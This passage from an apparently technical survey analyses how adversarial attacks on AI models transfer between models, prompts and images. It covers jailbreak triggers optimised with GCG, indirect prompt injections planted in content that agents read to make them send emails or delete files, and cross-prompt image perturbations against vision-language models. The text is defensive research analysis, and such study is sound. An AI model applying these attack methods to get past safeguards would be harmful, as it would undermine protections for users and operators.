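The models that held up best had all been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers had used these methods on six of the 13 models, from the Llama2, Gemma and Starling families. Both methods use comparisons between better and worse replies to the same request, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies, which may include refusals.

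To compare the two approaches, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B on conversations that included replies from Llama2-7B-Chat. The resulting model, DistilLlama2-7B, looked safe on harmful requests with no trigger attached. Across five sets of these requests, it gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling-7B-β and none for Llama2-7B-Chat. Saferpaca-7B, which they made by fine-tuning the same base model on general instructions and 2,000 safety examples, averaged 2.1%.

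When the researchers optimised triggers directly on the supervised models, success rates rose sharply within the first few steps, whereas progress on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β was slow and erratic. Transferred triggers had almost no effect on those two models, even when they came from the best of 21 source sets (three triggers each). They often worked on Saferpaca-7B and on Koala-7B, another chatbot fine-tuned on the replies of larger models.

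Whether a model refuses plain requests is therefore a poor guide to whether a trigger developed on another model will work on it. The most useful comparison is between DistilLlama2-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat, because they share an architecture, a tokeniser and a base model. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since the models also differ in the amount and content of their tuning data. Supervised tuning doesn't guarantee that triggers will transfer either, as they sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety.

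### Typos and synonyms in ordinary instructions

Changes to a prompt's wording can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, although most work on adversarial text concerns harmful requests. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered only the instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive", and left the review itself unchanged. It adapted seven existing attacks, which introduce typos, replace words with synonyms, add irrelevant text or imitate the phrasing of people who speak other languages. The attacks search for the version of the instruction that lowers performance most across a dataset. The tests used 13 datasets, covering tasks from sentiment analysis to translation and mathematics.

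They measured the damage with a performance-drop rate:

drop = 1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the original instruction)

Drops are measured relative to the original score, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 0.25, and a fall from 40% to 20% is a drop of 0.5. A negative drop means the model scored higher with the altered instruction. Averaged over models and datasets, the drops were 0.31 and 0.33 for the two attacks that replace words, and 0.17 and 0.21 for the two that introduce typos. The average drop for individual models ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4 and for Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, to 0.69 for Vicuna-13B.

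GPT-4's low figure comes from transferred attacks. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the instructions they had optimised against ChatGPT, where the average drop was 0.18. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may look robust simply because those instructions transferred poorly.

In a separate test, they took the altered instructions that had lowered one model's score the most and gave them to other models. With BertAttack, one of the two synonym attacks, the mean drop was 0.18 from Flan-T5-large to ChatGPT and 0.05 in the other direction. The standard deviations, 0.32 and 0.17, were larger than the means, so the drop varied widely between instructions and datasets. For example, if a quarter of cases lost three quarters of their score and the rest lost nothing, the mean would be about 0.19 and the standard deviation about 0.32. Some altered instructions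 might have raised the score, which would also make the standard deviation large relative to the mean.

BertAttack's drop also varied widely across all models, where most attacks were direct, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.34. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models, but the standard deviation alone still cannot distinguish a transferred attack from a direct one. The smaller mean drop for transferred attacks is better evidence that transfer was weak.

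The strangest result came from testing Vicuna with instructions that BertAttack had altered to mislead Flan-UL2. The mean drop was −0.70, with a standard deviation of 3.18, so on average Vicuna scored 1.7 times as high with the altered instructions as with the originals. The drop is relative to the original score, so it cannot exceed 1 (a fall to zero), but a gain can be many times larger if the original score was low. If a score rises from 5% to 75%, the drop is 1 − 15 = −14. One such case in twenty, with no change in the other nineteen, gives a mean of −0.70 and a standard deviation of about 3.05. The published figures could therefore come from a few very large gains where Vicuna had followed the original instruction poorly, and they don't show that the altered instructions usually helped.

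### Measurements since 2025

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and attackers have turned to agents, language models that can use tools such as email. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, optimised such injections with GCG on the open model Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so they needed no judge. They made some injections for a single task and others, which they call universal, for a collection of tasks.

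| Target model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The injections kept much of their effect within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it elsewhere. On Qwen3-32B, the universal injections kept about three quarters of their success rate and the single-task ones about two fifths. An injection that works on many tasks may therefore depend less on the details of one model. These figures are favourable to the attacker because Hofer and colleagues tested only injections that had worked on the source model.

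The table may also overstate how much the optimised text contributed to the successes on the larger Qwen models. Each injection states the attacker's goal in plain words alongside the nonsense, and those words alone could have caused some of the successes. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction by itself succeeded about 25% of the time in tasks on the messaging service Slack and about 20% in banking tasks, but almost never in the other two groups of tasks.

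GPT-5 was still vulnerable to injections, even though attacks transferred to it poorly. Hofer and colleagues used an attack that refines readable text by querying GPT-5 itself, and the best version succeeded in 4.7% of attempts. Over four independent runs, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs of user task and attacker's goal.

Attacks written by people transfer differently, at least from robust models to weaker ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on the most robust model to 8.5% on the least robust. When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on the most robust models transferred broadly, at rates of 44% to 81%, while those from vulnerable models rarely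 worked on more robust ones.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found the same asymmetry with optimised strings. They generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small models. Strings from Llama-3.2-1B, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than strings from Qwen did on Llama.

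Similarity between models may help to predict which pairs share weaknesses, but it cannot predict in which direction attacks will transfer better. The similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used to predict transfer gives the same value whichever model is the source, and they averaged transfer in the two directions before comparing it with similarity.

Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. They used the refusal direction, which is the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at one layer. If v is this direction, a is the vector for a harmful request and a′ is the vector for the same request with the string attached, they define the string's push as

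push = a·v − a′·v

A large push means the string has made the request look less like one the model refuses. For strings moved from Llama to Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other measures at their averages. From Qwen to Llama, there were too few successes to find any significant relationship. The first result is a correlation, but it suggests that a string might work on a model it was never optimised on as long as it moves that model's own vectors away from refusal.

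Angell's group tested whether similarity causes transfer by changing the source model. They fine-tuned a student model from one family on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the student's own refusals to preserve its refusal behaviour. Across three pairs of models, the largest rise in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then optimised GCG strings on the original student and on the fine-tuned one, and tried both sets on the teacher. The strings from the fine-tuned student always worked better. The teacher had not changed, so weakened safeguards cannot explain the result. However, fine-tuning on a teacher's replies makes both the student's wording and its internal vectors more like the teacher's, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

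### Which causes the experiments isolate

Differences in post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot, are the best-supported explanation for failed transfer. DistilLlama2-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat started from the same base model, but triggers worked much more easily on one than on the other. The competition's organisers also concluded that model family and training method mattered more for robustness than general capability. Neither result shows which part of the training is responsible.

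Variation between optimisation runs is a separate cause. Meade and colleagues' three triggers for Llama2-7B-Chat averaged 38.0% on new requests, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points. Reporting only the best trigger shows what an attacker willing to repeat the optimisation could achieve, rather than the result of a typical run. Variation between runs could alone explain much of the gap between Zou's figure for this model and Meade's average. Unlucky runs are a less plausible explanation for the failures on preference-trained models, since even the best of the 21 source sets had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β.

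Tokenisers could interfere with transfer because an attacker optimises a sequence of tokens but sends text, which another model may split differently. The two models then receive slightly different inputs, whereas Gupta and colleagues assume the same input when they argue that data-space attacks transfer. None of these experiments changed only the tokeniser. Triggers failed to transfer between the two Llama2 models even though the models share a tokeniser, and strings from Llama-3.2 sometimes worked on Qwen, which has a different one. A tokeniser mismatch therefore does not by itself determine whether an attack transfers, but it might still weaken many attacks.

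Meade and colleagues concentrated on open models because hidden filters and updates make results on commercial systems hard to interpret. A company may have blocked known triggers, added a filter on inputs or outputs, or changed the instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Their zero results on open models show that transfer can fail without such changes. But those results do not explain the rates below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the cause could be training, filtering or differences between those models and Qwen3-4B. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to run the same model with its filters off, which outsiders can rarely do.

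## Why an attack made for one prompt often fails under another

Attacks can fail to transfer even when the model stays the same. A vision-language model computes its output from an image x and a prompt t, so fixing the prompt leaves a function of the image alone, f_t(x) = f(x, t). "Is there a bicycle in this picture?" and "Describe this picture" give two such functions. They share every weight, but their outputs depend on the pixels in different ways, so a perturbation fitted to one may have little effect on the other.

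A first-order approximation shows how this happens. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss under prompt t. A small perturbation δ raises that loss by about δ·g_t, so its effect under another prompt depends on how well it lines up with that prompt's gradient. Take an image of four pixels with these gradients under two prompts (the numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment):

g₁ = (2, −1, 1, −2)

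g₂ = (1, 2, −1, −2)

The attacker may change each pixel by at most one unit and knows only the first prompt, so they follow the signs of g₁ and choose δ = (1, −1, 1, −1). This raises the loss under the first prompt by 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 units and changes the loss under the second by 1 − 2 − 1 + 2 = 0. The two gradients point partly in the same direction, with a cosine of 0.3 between them, but under the second prompt the increases from the first and fourth pixels happen to cancel the decreases from the other two.

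Suppose the attacker fits the perturbation to both prompts by adding the gradients. The sum is (3, 1, 0, −4), and its signs give δ = (1, 1, 0, −1). The first loss rises by 3 units and the second by 5. The attacker loses half the effect under the first prompt but gets a perturbation that works under both. The third pixel does not affect the total increase, so the attacker can choose its value freely. Raising it by one unit makes both increases 4, which is the highest the smaller increase can be.

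A real attack takes hundreds of steps, and the gradients change along the way. The example therefore shows why an attack fitted to one prompt can fail under another, but not how often this happens.

### One image under many prompts

Luo and colleagues measured this on three vision-language models: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and an open version of Flamingo with 9 billion parameters. They used photographs from the MS-COCO collection and allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255. The prompts asked for a one-word classification, a caption, or an answer to a question, either general or specific to the photograph. The target reply was "unknown".

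The simplest version of the attack uses a fixed list of k prompts and looks for the perturbation that solves

minimise L(f(x + δ, t₁), T) + … + L(f(x + δ, t_k), T)

where T is the target text. With k = 1, the perturbation made Flamingo reply "unknown" to only 22% of prompts.

Luo's group also proposed a stronger method, the cross-prompt attack (CroPA), which varies the prompts during the optimisation. At each step it picks a prompt at random and adjusts the image to make the target text more likely. At regular intervals it also adjusts the prompt's embeddings, in the direction that makes the target text less likely. If η is the change to the embeddings, the attack solves

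minimise over δ, maximise over η: L(f(x + δ, t + η), T)

The image therefore has to work against increasingly difficult versions of each prompt. As with choosing 4 and 4 in the example above, the attacker optimises for a hard case instead of a total. The attacker then discards η and tests the image with ordinary prompts.

| Prompts used in the optimisation | Flamingo, fixed prompts | Flamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, fixed prompts | BLIP-2, CroPA |
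|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 100 | 60% | 77% | 69% | 92% |

With fixed prompts, the attack success rate stopped improving at about ten prompts. One likely reason is that the prompts are similar, since many ask whether some object is visible in the picture. Ten may already cover most of the variety in the collection, and if so, the plateau is weak evidence about other kinds of prompts. CroPA did better than the simple method at every number of prompts, but with a single prompt its advantage was only about as large as the gain from giving the simple method a few more prompts. On Flamingo, CroPA with one prompt did worse than the simple method with five, and on BLIP-2 the two were about equal.

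Two further results fit the idea that the simple attack overfits to its prompts. With one prompt, running the optimisation beyond 300 steps hardly improved transfer. The second result comes from a variant that updates image and prompt together. Among the step sizes tried for the embedding updates, the one that gave the best transfer did not give the lowest final loss, so the images that fitted their training conditions most closely did not transfer best.

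Allowing larger perturbations did not solve the problem either. Doubling the limit from 16 to 32 steps raised CroPA's success rate on Flamingo from 74% to 75%, and that of the simple attack with ten prompts from 62% to 64%. Halving the 16-step limit to 8 cut the rates to 45% and 39%. A larger limit therefore helps the attack up to a point, beyond which something else restricts it, plausibly disagreement between prompts.

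Even the best of these images did not work under every prompt. With ten prompts, CroPA succeeded on 98% of the questions specific to the photograph but only 34% of requests for a caption. Its overall rate varied with the target text, from 55% for "not sure" to 87% for "metaphor", and Luo and colleagues found no connection between the rate and the words' meaning, length or frequency. Placing two example images before the question lowered CroPA's success rate from 74% to 70% and the simple attack's from 62% to 54%.

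Attacks appear to transfer across prompts much better when the attacker only wants the output to change. A perturbation fitted to one prompt then succeeded 61% of the time on Flamingo, and fitting it to ten fixed prompts raised this only to 66%. On captioning alone, the one-prompt rate was 76%, compared with 5% in the targeted attack. Some of these successes may be harmless rephrasings, because any difference in wording counts as a success and a model can caption a photograph correctly in many ways.

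Most of the attacks failed when the photograph or the model changed along with the prompt. Luo and colleagues found success rates close to zero when they changed both the prompt and the photograph, and also between models with very different architectures. They report transfer of around 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, though their detailed results for CroPA are 8% from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP and 6% in the other direction. The near-zero rate across photographs is not a general limit, because an attacker can compute one perturbation from many images, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for classifiers.

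An attacker who does not know the user's question can prepare for many questions in advance. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack designed for unknown questions performed about as well as attacks designed for known ones. Poor transfer from a single prompt is therefore a weakness of one way of building the attack, not a reliable defence.

### Traces of the original image

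Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more specific explanation in *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token at each position in its input, including the positions that hold the image. Yang's group examined these probabilities for a picture of a cat that an attacker had altered to make the model answer "dog". At most positions, the likeliest tokens still described a cat. The perturbation had made "dog" a likely answer to particular prompts but left much of the evidence for a cat in place, so another prompt could still lead the model to answer "cat".

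Some failed attacks still put the target word in the answer, but alongside content from the original photograph. For example, when BLIP-2 received a CroPA image made from a photograph of a horse, with the target "poison" and a request to categorise the content, it replied that "the horse is eating the poison".

Yang and colleagues' own method, the contextual injection attack (CIA), tries to change the model's predictions everywhere. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

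L = 0.36·L_image + 0.24·L_prompt + 0.40·L_output

L_image is low when the model predicts the target word at the image positions, and L_prompt is low when it predicts a sentence such as "This image shows a dog" at the prompt positions. L_output is the usual loss on the reply. The attacker still changes only the pixels. On BLIP-2, CIA's average success rate over 21 target words was 83.5%, compared with 67.5% for CroPA, 47.1% for attacks optimized on several fixed prompts and 37.0% for attacks optimized on one. On LLaVA, CIA reached 59.1% and CroPA 33.9%.

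These figures only partly support the explanation. CIA's success fell to 48.7% when Yang and colleagues kept only the image term, and to 44.7% when they kept only the prompt term. The image-only version had the lowest loss at the image positions, meaning it made the target word most likely where traces of the original picture should matter most. Yet it did little better than the attack with several fixed prompts, so removing the cat from the image positions is evidently not enough. The target word also matters. CIA reached 86.7% for "good" but only 37.0% for "bad", where CroPA reached 62.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that words for emotions and attitudes are hard to express in an image, but that would not explain such a gap between two words of the same kind.

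The comparison with CroPA also depends on how CroPA was run. For the target "unknown" on BLIP-2, Luo's group reported 86% for CroPA with ten prompts. Yang's group measured 55.5%, using different photographs but the same limit on the perturbation. CIA's 81.6% for that target is well above Yang's figure and slightly below Luo's.

Other attacks target the image encoder, which in many vision-language models does not read the prompt. An attacker who distorts the encoder's output therefore does not need to fit the perturbation to any question. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) used a non-targeted attack of this kind and found that the altered images misled models on different types of question and transferred between models with the same image encoder. This result is compatible with the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer between such models, because destroying information is easier than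 making a model give one chosen reply.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a targeted attack with a similar aim, which makes the model treat one object in the picture as another. In its examples, a single altered image changed the caption, the category of a region, and the results of locating and detecting objects, all in a consistent way. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they cannot establish a success rate. They suggest that an attack on the apparent content of a picture might transfer across prompts better than an attack on a particular answer, because a model that mistakes a cat for a dog will make related mistakes on many prompts.

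### One adversarial text across many images

The same problem arises when the attack is in the text and the image changes. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, optimised a string of tokens, placed after a given question, to make the model return a chosen reply whatever the image. In their scenario, a user copies a prompt template from a website without noticing the added string, then uses it with their own photographs.

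Optimising the string on several images at once produced the target reply "I'm sorry" only 43% of the time on MS-COCO photographs with the model MiniGPT-4. GhostPrompt reached 62% by changing the images during the optimisation to make each one as difficult as possible for the current string. This is CroPA with the roles of image and text exchanged. When a string was optimised on 1,000 unaltered images, its success rate rose quickly at first but levelled off well below GhostPrompt's. As with Luo's prompts, using more ordinary inputs helped less than searching for difficult ones.

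| Model | Several images, "I'm sorry" | GhostPrompt, "I'm sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 43% | 62% |
| BLIP-2 | 40% | 60% |
| InstructBLIP | 35% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28% | 32% |

The method gained only 4 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5, so its advantage depends heavily on the model. The attacker had full access to the model in these tests, and all four models date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. Zeng and colleagues also tested a defence that splits the input into tokens differently, and it reduced GhostPrompt's success on MiniGPT-4 by less than 10 percentage points, to 54%. This is more direct evidence that a different tokenisation need not stop an adversarial string than comparisons between models are, because the model stayed the same. However, the strings came from an unusual optimisation over many images, and more fragile strings might succeed less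 often.

### Text prompts in CLIP

Researchers can vary the attacker's prompt and the user's prompt separately with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. One encoder turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity. An attacker usually changes the image so that it matches the text for the correct class less well. The gradient for this attack depends on the wording of that text.

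Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, used the same six prompt templates for attack and classification, and tested all 36 combinations. Four templates were natural, such as "a photo of a [class]" or the class name alone, and two put random letters or numbers before the class name. They averaged the results over 11 datasets, using an image encoder that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. For five of the six classification templates, the attack was strongest when it used the same template. For the sixth, a different template made the attack stronger by 0.06 percentage points.

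However, using the wrong template weakened the attack only slightly. In the most extreme mismatch, where the attacker used random letters and the classifier used "this is a photo of a [class]", accuracy under attack was 13.8%, compared with 10.6% for the strongest attack. With hand-written templates, the model classified about 33% of unaltered images correctly, so the mismatched attack removed roughly 19 percentage points of accuracy and the strongest one roughly 22. The difference between "a photo of a [class]" and "an image of a [class]" was at most 0.2 points. These figures support the claim that knowing the prompt helps an attacker a little, but not Li and colleagues' conclusion that it is vital.

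CLIP's design probably explains much of the contrast with Flamingo. The prompt does not affect how CLIP encodes the image, and all six templates contain the class name, so their text vectors for a given class may well be similar. In Flamingo, the prompt can change both the task and the form of the answer. Also, any wrong class counts as a success against CLIP, whereas Luo's targeted attack succeeded only if the model gave one exact reply.

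The defender's choice of prompt also affected accuracy, which under the matching attack was 8.5% with the random letters and about 10.6% with "this is a photo of a [class]". The random letters may also make CLIP worse at classifying unaltered images, which could explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues took the result as a reason to train the prompt itself on adversarial images.

### Ordinary prompts that transfer badly

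Prompts can also transfer badly without any attack. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts that varied in grammar and vocabulary, and tested them on five language models and six datasets. The models had between 1.3 and 30 billion parameters, and some had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow written instructions. Each model chose between fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no", on 500 examples per prompt.

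The best prompt for one dataset or model was often a bad choice for another. OPT-IML 1.3B, the smaller instruction-tuned model, scored 97.6% on the IMDB film reviews with its best prompt, "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." With the same prompt, it did barely better than chance on SST, another collection of film reviews. When Leidinger and colleagues moved the best prompts for these two datasets to other models, accuracy often dropped by more than 20 percentage points. Even replacing "must" with "might" lowered the average accuracy of OPT 30B on SST by 17 points.

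Picking the best of many prompts makes some decline likely, because luck may have raised the chosen prompt's score. But with 500 examples, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so such luck cannot explain drops of 20 points. Prompt length, word frequency and how predictable the prompt was to the model did not consistently explain the differences either.

These results suggest that an attacker or evaluator who has tried one wording can't assume the result holds for others. They also show that readable text found without a gradient search can lose its effect on a new model. A person selected these prompts for their effect on one model and dataset, much as GCG selects a trigger for its effect on a source model, and that selection alone was enough to produce poor transfer.

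But Leidinger and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, which does not determine whether a perturbation will transfer. Two prompts can give equal accuracy while their loss gradients point in different directions, as in the four-pixel example, or differ in accuracy but respond to the same perturbation in much the same way. A large difference in accuracy might even make a non-targeted attack appear to transfer well, if the evaluator counts answers that were already wrong under the second prompt as successes.

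To connect the two findings, a researcher would have to measure, for many pairs of prompts on one model, how often the model gives the same answers to unaltered inputs under both prompts and how well attacks transfer between them. If attacks transferred best between prompts with similar answers, a developer could use ordinary accuracy tests to judge which prompts share a weakness. Leidinger recommends that benchmarks use a large and varied set of prompts and report the spread of the results as well as the average. Until someone does such a study, this is a sensible approach for attacks too.

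## How robust tuned models are to attacks aimed at them

Freezing most of a pretrained model's weights does not reliably make the tuned model harder to attack. Image classifiers tuned without adversarial training lose much of their accuracy to faint perturbations, whichever common tuning method the developer uses. When the developer does use adversarial training, full fine-tuning usually produces more robust classifiers than LoRA does. Prompt-tuned models can look highly robust, but only if the evaluator computes the attack on the base model without the tuned prompt.

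### Why freezing weights might help or hurt

A model with few trainable parameters is less able to fit the quirks of a small training set. If some of those quirks are fragile features like those Ilyas and colleagues described, freezing most weights might keep the model from relying on them.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) offers some support for this argument. Adversarial training is faster with the single-step fast gradient sign method, but the model may suddenly lose its resistance to all but single-step attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The study found that fine-tuned models were less prone to this than models trained from scratch, and that parameter-efficient tuning reduced the risk further. However, this result concerns the stability of training, and a model can train stably without becoming very robust.

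The opposing argument is that frozen weights also limit how much robustness a model can learn. If the frozen early layers react strongly to a small change in the image, the few trainable parameters have to compensate.

The frozen weights may also be public, in which case an attacker who downloads the base model knows almost every weight in the tuned one. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) is designed to defend against this threat. It assumes that perturbations computed on a public image encoder will fool classifiers built on it, even after fine-tuning.

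### Four tuning methods under gradient attacks

Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, compared four tuning methods on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Visual prompt tuning added 20 trainable vectors to that sequence. Adapters sat after the main parts of each layer, while AdaptFormer ran a similar module alongside one part. The fourth method was LoRA at rank 8. The baseline was linear probing, which trains only the final classification layer.

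The researchers used 19 image datasets, with 1,000 training images and 500 test images from each. The attack, five-step projected gradient descent (PGD), could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Each column is a target model, and each row after the first is the model on which the researchers computed the attack.

| Source of the attack | Linear probe | Visual prompts | Adapters | AdaptFormer | LoRA |
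|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.3 | 59.5 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Linear probe | 23.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 49.8 | 53.1 |
| Visual prompts | 29.9 | 25.3 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 53.0 |
| Adapters | 36.7 | 43.3 | 31.3 | 40.7 | 49.1 |
| AdaptFormer | 32.3 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| LoRA | 37.3 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 32.0 |

Which method is most robust to direct attack depends on the measure. Ruan and colleagues concluded that linear probing is, because it lost the fewest percentage points (33.3, compared with 35.7 for LoRA). But it was also the least accurate method before the attack, so it had fewer points to lose. Under attack, it was right only 23.0% of the time, the lowest of the five methods, and it kept 41% of its original accuracy while LoRA kept 47%. LoRA, adapters and AdaptFormer differ by about one point or less under direct attack, too little to rank them.

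Robustness did not consistently rise or fall with the number of trained parameters. LoRA's accuracy under attack was 30.8% at rank 4, 29.3% at rank 16 and 33.6% at rank 64. For adapters, accuracy under attack fell from 31.9% with the smallest modules to 25.8% with the largest, which were also about 10 points less accurate on unaltered images. For visual prompts, it rose from 20.7% to 29.0% as the number of vectors increased from 10 to 200.

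Attacks transferred best between similar methods. A perturbation computed on the model with adapters lowered AdaptFormer's accuracy by 28 points, about three quarters of the drop from a direct attack, but lowered LoRA's by only 19. LoRA kept the highest average accuracy against attacks from other methods, at 50.8%. A direct attack reduced its accuracy to 32.0%, so its advantage is mostly that other methods' attacks transfer poorly to it.

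The linear-probe row approximates an attacker who has the public base model and some data for the task. This attack lowered the LoRA model's score by 14.7 points, or 41% of the direct attack's effect, and the visual-prompt model's score by 22.5 points, or 66%. An attacker can therefore do substantial damage without the tuned parameters, although access to them makes the attack much stronger.

Ruan and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether freezing weights helps. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) says that a comprehensive comparison of fine-tuned models across attacks and datasets is still missing.

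### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tuned a vision transformer with seven methods, including full fine-tuning. They attacked it repeatedly during training with PGD, which could change each colour value by at most 1 out of 255. None of the models had adversarial training.

Most methods reached about 90% accuracy on unaltered images from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, within 1,000 training steps. Their accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. The same rise and fall appeared across methods and datasets. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the model first adapts its pretrained features to the task, then gains its last few points of accuracy from fragile features in the new data. The timing fits this explanation, but they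 did not test which features the models used.

A developer could stop training early to keep some robustness, but the model would be less accurate. To compare this trade-off across methods, Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against robustness for every saved version of a model. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

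BitFit, which trains only the constants (biases) that a network adds to its weighted sums, had the largest area on the two simplest datasets. Compacter, a compressed form of adapter, had the largest on the other three. Full fine-tuning had an area of 0.11 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.21 for BitFit and 0.14 for LoRA. On Caltech-256, however, its area of 0.26 was larger than LoRA's 0.23 and ordinary adapters' 0.21, though smaller than Compacter's 0.34. Linear probing had the smallest area on three of the five datasets, even though it trains the fewest parameters.

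Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why tuning more weights might make a model more fragile. Suppose an input has d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with variance 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. A classifier that averages them is right 99% of the time if

η ≥ 2.33 / √d

With more features, each one can be weaker, so an attacker needs a smaller change to reverse it. For k tuned weights, the paper replaces d with k + d in its bound, so full fine-tuning (k = d) lowers the bound to 2.33/√(2d).

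This step does not follow, because in the paper's model the tuned weights apply to the same d features as the frozen ones. Full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes no predictions and leaves the bound at 2.33/√d. Li and colleagues call the result preliminary, and their experiments are much better evidence.

Accuracy on images from other domains, such as sketches of the same kinds of objects, levelled off during tuning and did not fall sharply after an early peak. A developer who tested only on these images would have missed the loss of robustness to attacks.

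### Attacks that leave out the tuned prompt

A tuned prompt changes the function an attacker has to fool, much as the user's question does with a vision-language model. The frozen model's output for image x, f(x), and its output with the tuned prompt θ, f(θ, x), can therefore have different gradients.

In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) showed that measured robustness can depend heavily on whether the attack takes the prompt into account. They trained prompts on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, computing the training attacks on the frozen model without its prompt. The prompted model classified 93.2% of unaltered images correctly, and 87.6% under a ten-step PGD attack that was also computed without the prompt. When they repeated the attack with the prompt included at every step, accuracy fell to 1.2%. This second attack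 is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence in use.

The attack that omitted the prompt was in effect a transfer attack from the bare model to the prompted model. The prompt had been trained to resist perturbations computed on the bare model. Eskandar and colleagues call the problem gradient obfuscation, which means that a defence deprives an attacker of useful gradients. But an attacker could compute the prompted model's gradients and use them, so the test was at fault.

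In the first set of results, the single-step attack reduced accuracy to 78.9%, further than the ten-step attack did. This was a warning sign, because extra steps should normally strengthen an attack against the model it is optimised on. They can make it less effective against a different model if they fit the perturbation too closely to the one used for optimisation.

ADAPT, the method that Eskandar and colleagues propose, includes the prompt when it computes the training attacks. It minimises

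L(f(θ, x), y) + λ·L_adv

where the first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and λ sets the weight of the second. In one version, L_adv is the classification loss on the attacked image. In the other, it measures how far the model's predictions for the attacked and unaltered images differ. They put trainable vectors at every layer and also tuned the classifier and the step that converts image patches into vectors. This came to 820,000 parameters, about 1% of the model's 86 million.

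The results below give these models' accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under several attacks. The transfer attack uses adversarial images made with other pretrained models. The query attack needs no gradients. It submits altered images to the target model and observes the outputs. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks. TRADES is an established form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images.

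| Training method | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack | Adaptive PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, standard adversarial training | 94.8 | 66.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Prompts, TRADES | 92.6 | 66.3 | 11.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Prompts, ADAPT (classification loss) | 79.1 | 58.2 | 43.1 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| Prompts, ADAPT (difference in predictions) | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 18.1 |
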